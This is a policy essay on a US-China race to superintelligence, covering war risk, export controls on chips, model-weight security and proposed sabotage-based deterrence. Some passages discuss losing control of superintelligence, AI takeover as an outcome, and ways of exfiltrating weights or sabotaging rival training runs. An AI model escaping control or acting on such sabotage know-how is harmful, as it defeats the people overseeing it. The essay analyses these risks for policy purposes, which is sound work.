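Suppose China's leaders learn that an American project will soon produce AI that can find their submarines and disable their missiles. They can wait until Washington can dictate terms to them, or they can try to stop the project while their own weapons still work. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but Katzke and Futerman think China's leaders might gamble on a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and hope the United States would not reply with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the players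 who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

The United States could escape this danger if China did not realise what superintelligence could do, but then China would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. It could also escape if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely because foreign intelligence services would notice the electricity use, the construction and the movements of well-known researchers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but the two countries would then be so close that neither could spare time for safety.

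Better security doesn't solve the problem. It could keep Chinese spies from stealing the American project's results and using them to speed up China's work, but China's leaders may then see an attack as the only way to avoid defeat.

Past cases only partly support this fear. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. No country has attacked a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from developing a new weapon.

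Rendall and colleagues also have doubts. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may fail to stop a rival's programme, and few governments would risk nuclear war over what looks like harmless research. But leaders might take that risk if they could see that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. President Kennedy put the chance of war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the *Manhattan Trap* argument.

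A race could also lead to a war that nobody planned. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles and aircraft, so each side might believe it was ahead. One side might not know that hackers had already broken into its command systems. Rendall and colleagues also worry that a nuclear power falling behind might let AI make launch decisions. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating a nuclear launch.

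Taiwan is an obvious place for such a war to start, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and Chinese retaliation as a snowball, and predicts that a cornered China will look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

### Losing control, or simply losing

Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of losing control of superintelligence is greatest in the same conditions that would make a race worth winning, though they take no position on how likely that loss is. AI that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. A country could get that far ahead only if its AI improved extremely fast, probably by doing AI research itself. Engineers might then have to rely on safety methods designed for much weaker systems, with no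 time to develop new ones.

Rendall and colleagues add a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several developers can take a step that affects everybody, the least cautious one decides whether it happens, and a race gives them all a reason to decide quickly. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will switch it on.

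Some advocates of winning the race also recognise this danger. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Later that year he co-wrote a strategy paper warning that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

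Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States could lose the race. An American sprint might even help China win, which is the outcome the United States would be trying to prevent. The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American design because spies inside the Manhattan Project had passed on the plans. A crash programme for superintelligence would also produce something worth stealing. It might even persuade the Chinese government to fully back a goal that it now leaves largely to companies, and China's advantages in electricity and manufacturing would then count for more.

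### What a race does to power at home

If AI could overpower China, whoever controlled it could also overpower every institution in the United States. Katzke and Futerman write that a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. They ask in AI Frontiers how courts could enforce rulings against the people in control. A slow and careful American project would face the same problem, but a race makes it worse because the project has to move quickly and secretly, before the public and its representatives have decided whom the AI should obey and when it should refuse.

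Secrecy kept elected officials ignorant of the original Manhattan Project. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an investigation into wartime spending, began asking about one of the project's plants. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima.

Emergencies also tempt presidents to take more power. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and he returned them. Unlike steel mills, superintelligent AI might help a president defy a court.

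Governments and companies can also combine their powers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, telephone companies helped the National Security Agency collect Americans' communications without court warrants. *The New York Times* revealed this in 2005, and in 2008 Congress shielded the companies from lawsuits. The government justified the collection by citing the threat of terrorism. A government racing China could cite the rivalry to make similar requests of an AI company, which already holds many of its users' private conversations.

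The American government has already used its power over AI companies forcefully. Its June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a commentary by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, the company could not easily separate foreign users from Americans, so the order ended everyone's access to its best models.

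The AI industry also influences the government. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, lists Trump appointees who came from the industry, including Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the idea of an arms race is a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government support.

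The companies have used the same idea against regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests on powerful models. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", as Transformer reports. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill but gave other reasons, so the warning may not have been decisive. A year later, OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every request, including one for looser copyright rules for training data. A political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

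Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration also cites competitors when it resists regulation. They refer to a September 2026 *New York Times* report that Trump said reining in AI required only a smart president. If a race removes the other restraints, citizens will have to rely on the president's judgement.

Rivalry strengthens the security services in China as well. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that AI could enable "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political and ideological security (VandeHei, 2026, *Inside China's mind on AI*). If officials can treat domestic criticism as a foreign attack, they have another reason to censor it. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. As Washington looks more threatening, Xi Jinping may find it easier to demand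 personal control of the most capable systems and to portray colleagues who object as weak on national security.

Rivalry has sometimes improved a democracy. In 1952 the U.S. Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial segregation supplied material for communist propaganda, and in 1954 the court ruled that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. American democracy also survived four decades of nuclear competition. But a president might be able to police a city with superintelligence, which is impossible with nuclear missiles.

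### Is China racing?

The answer depends on what China is supposed to be racing towards. Its government plainly wants to be a leader in AI, but it is much less clear that it is trying to build superintelligence before the United States does in order to dominate the world.

China's official plans concentrate on putting AI to use. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times and gives computing power its own chapter, and the government wants to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, according to VandeHei. But Transformer points out that the government's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led sprint would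 probably require.

Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion by the spring of 2026, far less than the $13 billion Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. This comparison understates total Chinese spending, since much of the money comes from established technology companies and state banks. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment, roughly $140 billion. Even so, Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips than American ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as pursuing other kinds of progress because of these constraints and Beijing's priorities.

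Chinese AI companies increasingly talk like their American competitors. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen experts and found less certainty than before that China was not pursuing AGI. According to a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building it. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to catch up in self-improving AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), whose author suspects that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

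Thompson quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to develop through robots and experience of the physical world, not through a sudden explosion of software. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is among them. Qian suggests that each country imagines a future suited to what it already has, chips in the United States and factories in China. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe, but he describes them as fast followers that expect American companies to solve the hard problems of safety first. If he is right, an American sprint toward AGI would make Chinese companies move faster too.

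The party appears to be starting to take superintelligence seriously. In November 2026 an article in its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers took the article as the journal's own view, but it didn't call for slowing down. That fear gives a government a reason to hold back, but a government that believes in an intelligence explosion may also decide that it must not come second.

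Some of the best-known research on the subject concludes that Americans largely invented the race. The article in Transformer draws on a 2026 paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. They trace how American companies have invoked China since 2017, when Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. Amadori and colleagues quote a similar argument, that the actual AGI race is mostly among American companies.

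Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for work at two research centres that shaped Biden's chip controls, and that the funder has close links with Anthropic. The article criticises that group too, which makes it more credible on this point. Rendall and colleagues agree that China is not obviously racing, at least in public, and note that there is no nuclear-style secrecy. But they rely heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so the two conclusions should not count as independent. Both look mostly at public behaviour, and a government that had decided to race might hide it.

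Chinese analysts often see the talk of a race as the problem. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that such talk "crowds out room for more meaningful policy". A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, thinks the race framing hides the roots of China's approach to AI, which he traces to its history of treating science as a means of national recovery and to the state's need to control society.

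In their Fudan University commentary, Yao and Guo are more suspicious. They read Amodei's policy proposals as an attempt to impress investors before Anthropic's stock market listing and to repair its relations with the Trump administration. They argue that mandatory safety tests would cost Anthropic little because it already runs them, but would burden small companies, universities and open-source developers. They also ask why Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States, when the danger doesn't stop at the border. That is a fair question, though his concern in that passage was a government turning such weapons on its own citizens. Fudan is a state university, and Yao and Guo don't apply the same scrutiny to Chinese companies' ties with the party.

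The evidence suggests that leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while their government mainly wants AI that is useful and controllable. That could change quickly, and an American sprint is one of the things most likely to change it. The United States would also find it hard to stop if it turned out to be racing alone. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but in late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having one. The work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only physicist known to have left on grounds of conscience.

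### Could both countries hold back?

Many people think the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Sheehan told Thompson that this dynamic is real, although he doubts that superintelligence would give China a decisive advantage.

Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to race only if the other does. They illustrate it with scores for each country. If both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that trusts its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too, because 10 is better than 2.

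Neither side has to trust the other completely. If *p* is the chance that the rival will hold back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9 (about 11%). With payoffs this lopsided, even a fairly unreliable way of checking on the other side would be enough to make holding back the better choice.

The weak point is the payoff of 2 for winning alone. It assumes that winning alone would be almost as bad as a race that both countries enter, because of war, loss of control and dictatorship at home. Aschenbrenner expects a victorious democracy to handle superintelligence well, so he might set that payoff at 12, which would turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. People can agree on the game theory and still disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is to the country that controls it.

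Even a government that sees the danger might build superintelligence. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If it could be confident that the chance of China building was below 10%, the same calculation would lead it to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

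### Racing and not racing compared

Racing might make an American lead more likely, but it wouldn't guarantee one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has a 70% chance of leading in superintelligence if it doesn't race and an 85% chance if it does, and that China leads otherwise. Suppose also that a Chinese lead results in authoritarian control of superintelligence 90% of the time, and that an American lead without a race results in a dictatorship 5% of the time.

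Without racing, the American part of the risk is 70% × 5% = 3.5% and the Chinese part is 30% × 90% = 27%, for a total of 30.5%. Racing cuts the Chinese part to 15% × 90% = 13.5%. If the chance of dictatorship after an American lead stayed at 5%, the total would fall to about 18%, and racing would look clearly worthwhile.

But haste and secrecy could raise that 5%. If they raised it to 20%, the American part of the risk would become 85% × 20% = 17%, and the total would return to 30.5%. Racing therefore lowers the total risk only while the chance of a dictatorship after an American lead stays below 20%, so that chance could almost quadruple before racing became the worse choice.

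The margin shrinks if China responds by racing harder, because the United States then gains less from its own effort.

| Chance of an American lead if the United States races | Racing lowers the total risk only if the chance of dictatorship after an American lead stays below |
| --- | --- |
| 85% | 20% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 75% | 11% |
| 70% | 5% |

In the last row China has fully matched the American effort, so racing gains nothing and any added danger at home makes matters worse.

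These figures leave out war and loss of control. Suppose racing raises the chance of an American lead to 85% but doubles the chance that such a lead ends in dictatorship, to 10%. The total risk of dictatorship or authoritarian control is 22%, 8.5 percentage points lower than without a race. If the race also raised the chance of nuclear war or an AI takeover by more than about 8.5 points, someone who thought those outcomes just as bad should prefer not to race. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than tyranny should reach the same conclusion at a much smaller increase.

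## Export controls on chips and the security of AI models

Since October 2022 the United States has also tried to stay ahead of China by slowing it down, restricting sales of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. The policy targets chips because they are easier to keep from a rival than ideas are. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and the best ones come from a few companies in the United States and allied countries.

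A developer without enough chips trains weaker models, tests fewer ideas for new ones and runs fewer copies of those it has. The number of copies matters a great deal to a dictator who wants AI to do the work of officials and police.

### Where the bottlenecks lie

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. China cannot legally buy them (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, finds that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors onto a square millimetre. Taiwan's TSMC fits about twice as many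 for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese-made EUV machines until after 2030.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor through thousands of tiny wires. The supply of HBM is currently the tightest limit on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, and Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia if it used Chinese memory alone (11 × 9 = 99).

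Huawei's strongest chip of 2026 does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting more chips. One of its systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

### Tighter, looser and tighter again

The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and many other chipmaking tools. A year later it added more tools and extended the equipment controls to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. From November 2023 sellers also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations abroad. In December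 2024 the government restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. This left it unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia could now buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence (Quartz, 2026). A year later, the Commerce Department clarified that a 2023 licence requirement for such sales had remained in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

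Meanwhile, the administration loosened the rules for the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell. Since January 2026, officials have considered applications to sell it in China case by case instead of refusing them by default. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions for approval, including enough supply for American customers, independent testing in the United States and safeguards against remote use.

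The effect depends on how many chips officials approve. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so by Epoch's count three million H200s would have more than three times the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

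### How buyers get round the controls

Smugglers buy servers in one country and secretly send them on to China. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, as Anthropic notes. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

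Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted American chips in south-east Asian data centres. This was generally legal at the time because the controls covered the sale of chips, not access to them over the internet. Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate.

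Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, reduces the need for chips. Developers often do this with their own models, but American companies accuse Chinese ones of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy theirs. The copying company avoids much of the work of gathering data and finding good solutions by trial and error, though it still needs a fair amount of compute.

American companies can close suspicious accounts, but a customer with a large research project may look much like someone collecting training data. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that this kind of copying is illegal, which suggests current law is unclear. In the spring of 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it.

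### The law in December 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 mainly targets rented chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that provides significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. "Super intelligence" in the title means ordinary AI.

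Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting Chinese customers among linked data centres, because the rule counts those centres together. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. But a Chinese company might still evade the rule by using a local front company, because the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows.

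The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

Congress may tighten export controls further. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which the House could vote on that week. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, require businesses to track their chips, and require licences for remote access to AI chips. It would also press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment, though Congress softened that provision. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in*, notes that Washington still allows H200 exports to China case by case.

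China has proposed its own controls. In October 2026 it published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to offer access through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft could make it harder for a foreign dictator to get a Chinese company to install a restricted system in his country, or it could just let Beijing choose which dictators get such systems.

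### How much the controls achieve

Independent estimates of China's compute shortage are in the same range as Anthropic's, though somewhat lower. Epoch finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share at about 15% and the rest of the world's at 10%, which leaves the United States with 75%, or five times as much as China. The 11 to 1 ratio that Anthropic cites is a projection that assumes tighter American restrictions.

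| Measure | Independent estimates | Anthropic's figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American compute compared with Chinese | 7 to 1 (Epoch AI), 5 to 1 (AI Futures Project) | 11 to 1 if the United States tightens controls |
| Huawei's 2026 output as a share of Nvidia's | Under 4%, and at most 6% (Epoch AI) | 4% |
| American lead in models | Possibly up to nine months (Ahmed) | At least several months |

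Epoch puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would have to grow about 13-fold to reach half of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not be enough, but that claim is hard to reconcile with these figures.

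The controls explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. At the higher price, that spending buys about 16% as much compute as American companies get, close to the shares above. At the normal price, it would still buy only 25%. However, some Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the chips they wanted, so this calculation probably understates the effect of the controls.

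The difference in model quality is much smaller than the difference in compute. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the gap between the best American and Chinese models was 2.7% in the spring of 2026. In May 2023, seven months after the first controls, it was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's.

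Critics can reasonably take this as evidence that the controls failed. Supporters reply that smuggling, rented chips and distillation kept Chinese models close to American ones, and that Chinese companies might have caught up completely if they could have bought chips freely. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. There is stronger evidence that the controls limit how much AI China can run than that they limit how good its best models are.

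Export controls could delay a Chinese superintelligence, but they are too late to prevent mass surveillance in China. Huawei's data centre complex at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, but on paper it is nearly four times what the mass reading of messages described earlier would need.

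### Self-sufficiency, trust and incumbents

A common objection to the controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry, and there are signs that this is happening. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of new AI compute. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it used 50,000 Chinese processors to train a trillion-parameter model, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

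Anthropic replies that China launched its main chip industry programmes years before the controls. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours strict controls, adds that Beijing will protect its chipmakers from foreign competition whatever Washington does. Both have a point, but a ban still gives developers more reason to fix the software for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes that software as bug-prone and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

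How much export controls matter depends on when superintelligence arrives. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, so the controls could make a large difference if superintelligence arrives before then. If it takes until the 2040s, a few years' delay might matter less than the strong reasons the controls gave China to build a complete chip industry.

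Controls on chipmaking machines are easier to tighten without helping Huawei than controls on chips are. When the United States refuses to sell a chip, a Chinese customer may buy from Huawei instead, but Huawei's manufacturers have more trouble filling that order if ASML refuses to sell them machines.

Ding warns that controls may also damage the trust needed for agreements. China's government denounced the three measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). American negotiators could offer chips in return for limits on dangerous AI, but a ban written into law would prevent them from offering Blackwell chips for 18 months.

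The last objection is that controls protect incumbents such as Anthropic, though Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, has the opposite interest. The November rule also favours American companies directly, since buyers headquartered in the United States don't need the new licences for the five added countries.

Export controls on China also do not spread power within the United States. Epoch estimates that five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute.

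### Data centres in the Gulf monarchies

Most of the debate concerns China, but the United States also lets other authoritarian governments obtain its best chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 top Blackwell chips. G42's chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. Humain's chairman is the Saudi crown prince. These companies are therefore unlikely to resist their rulers as an independent private firm might.

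A Gulf monarch could seize a data centre by force. The November rule requires a licence for some later changes in how a data centre uses its chips, even if the current owner didn't buy them from the exporter. But American officials cannot enforce the rule inside another country without that government's help. They could respond to a seizure by cutting off new chips, spare parts and software updates, and American companies could withdraw their engineers.

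These penalties would be serious for a ruler who wanted frontier AI, because chips become outdated quickly, but they would matter much less to one who only wanted to watch his own subjects. At the rate worked out earlier for China, reading everyone's messages would take about 165 H100s in the United Arab Emirates, which has 11 million people, and 525 in Saudi Arabia, which has 35 million. A ruler could probably buy that many secretly, without American help.

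Quietly redirecting computing capacity might be harder to detect than a seizure. A state-owned operator could give a tenth of its capacity to the security services, or rent it to a Chinese company under another name. The chip tracking in the defence bill might reveal that chips had moved to another country, but not that someone else was using them in the same building.

In 2024, the United States introduced a vetting scheme meant to address this risk. Operators could be asked for details about their customers, and the host country had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe and secure, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). An assurance from a monarch does little to prevent that monarch from misusing the chips, so the United States would also need inspectors or technical means of checking who uses them.

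Supporters of the Gulf projects point to the region's money and energy, and warn that its rulers could buy chips from Huawei instead of American companies. That threat is weak now because Huawei can't make enough AI chips even for China. The United States can therefore demand strict conditions now, but it will lose some of that leverage once the data centres are full of chips and Chinese production has grown.

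War is another risk. Epoch wrote in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow the expansion of data centres, though it probably wouldn't derail construction worldwide.

### Protecting model weights from theft

Restricting chips achieves much less if a dictator can steal a finished model. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission, and can retrain it to drop its safeguards and obey a new owner.

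Copying a model costs far less than training one. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the copy would take about nine days, giving security staff more time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025.

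A foreign intelligence service could also bribe or threaten an employee, steal a password, tamper with a supplier's equipment or enter a data centre abroad. Companies can make theft harder by encrypting the weights, keeping them on few machines and requiring two people to approve access. Requiring two people also protects against a company head who wants a private copy, if the second person is free to refuse. But employees need to work with the weights to improve the model, so strict security slows research, and a company in a race has a reason to relax it.

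The United States briefly had a general export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced it for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The rule also set security requirements for some foreign data centres, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains. The Trump administration didn't enforce the rule and formally abolished the control on weights in November 2026. The government can still restrict particular models, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Restoring the general control would not by itself prevent theft, because licensing only affects people who obey the law.

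Chip controls would limit what a thief could do with a stolen model. If China stole a model that ran on Colossus 2, Horinger could run about one fourteenth as many copies. Those copies might still be enough to plan cyberattacks or help design the next model, but China would be at a serious disadvantage if the contest depended on running millions of AI researchers.

Security also can't keep a model from dictators if its developer publishes the weights. Chinese companies have done this with many of their models, though Anthropic reports that they now seem to be keeping the best ones private. A dictator can download a published model, remove its safeguards and run it on his own chips. If published models stay less than a year behind the frontier, even the best protection against theft would delay his access to equally capable AI by less than a year.

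## Deterrence, agreements and shared projects between the powers

The United States can restrict access to its chips and guard its models without a rival's consent. Four other ways of preventing one country from dominating the rest depend on what rivals do. Governments could threaten to sabotage each other's projects, slow down together, sign a treaty against superintelligence, or build it jointly. Any of these might divide power among several governments, but that would not necessarily protect people from their own rulers.

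### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) share the *Manhattan Trap* argument's concern that a country about to be overpowered might attack first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose using this threat as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any government that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

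Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and his colleagues want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, build large data centres far from cities and accept inspections. AI could carry out some of the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, so its owner wouldn't have to reveal secrets.

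The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, governments would instead strike before a rival finished its project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat could therefore work even if the victim never learned who struck it.

The saboteur needs to know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the point where a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They expect superintelligence to take months or years from there, which would leave time to intervene. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a country could approach such a line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Amodei's report that AI is already helping to build its successors strengthens this objection, because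 nobody can identify the day that help began.

Spies can count the buildings in a data centre more easily than they can judge how capable the models inside are. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this the main objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Governments could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. If each of two rivals had a 2% chance per year of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten years would be 33%.

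The threat also has to be believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration reserved the right to answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike.

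Suppose China's leaders think that nuclear war would be twice as bad as American domination, and that an attack on American data centres would carry a 10% risk of nuclear war. If the attack were certain to stop the American AI project, it would be worth that risk only if they thought the project had more than a 20% chance of leading to domination. If the attack had a 50% chance of working, they would have to think the chance of domination was more than 40%. American officials who knew this might reasonably ignore the threat of an attack.

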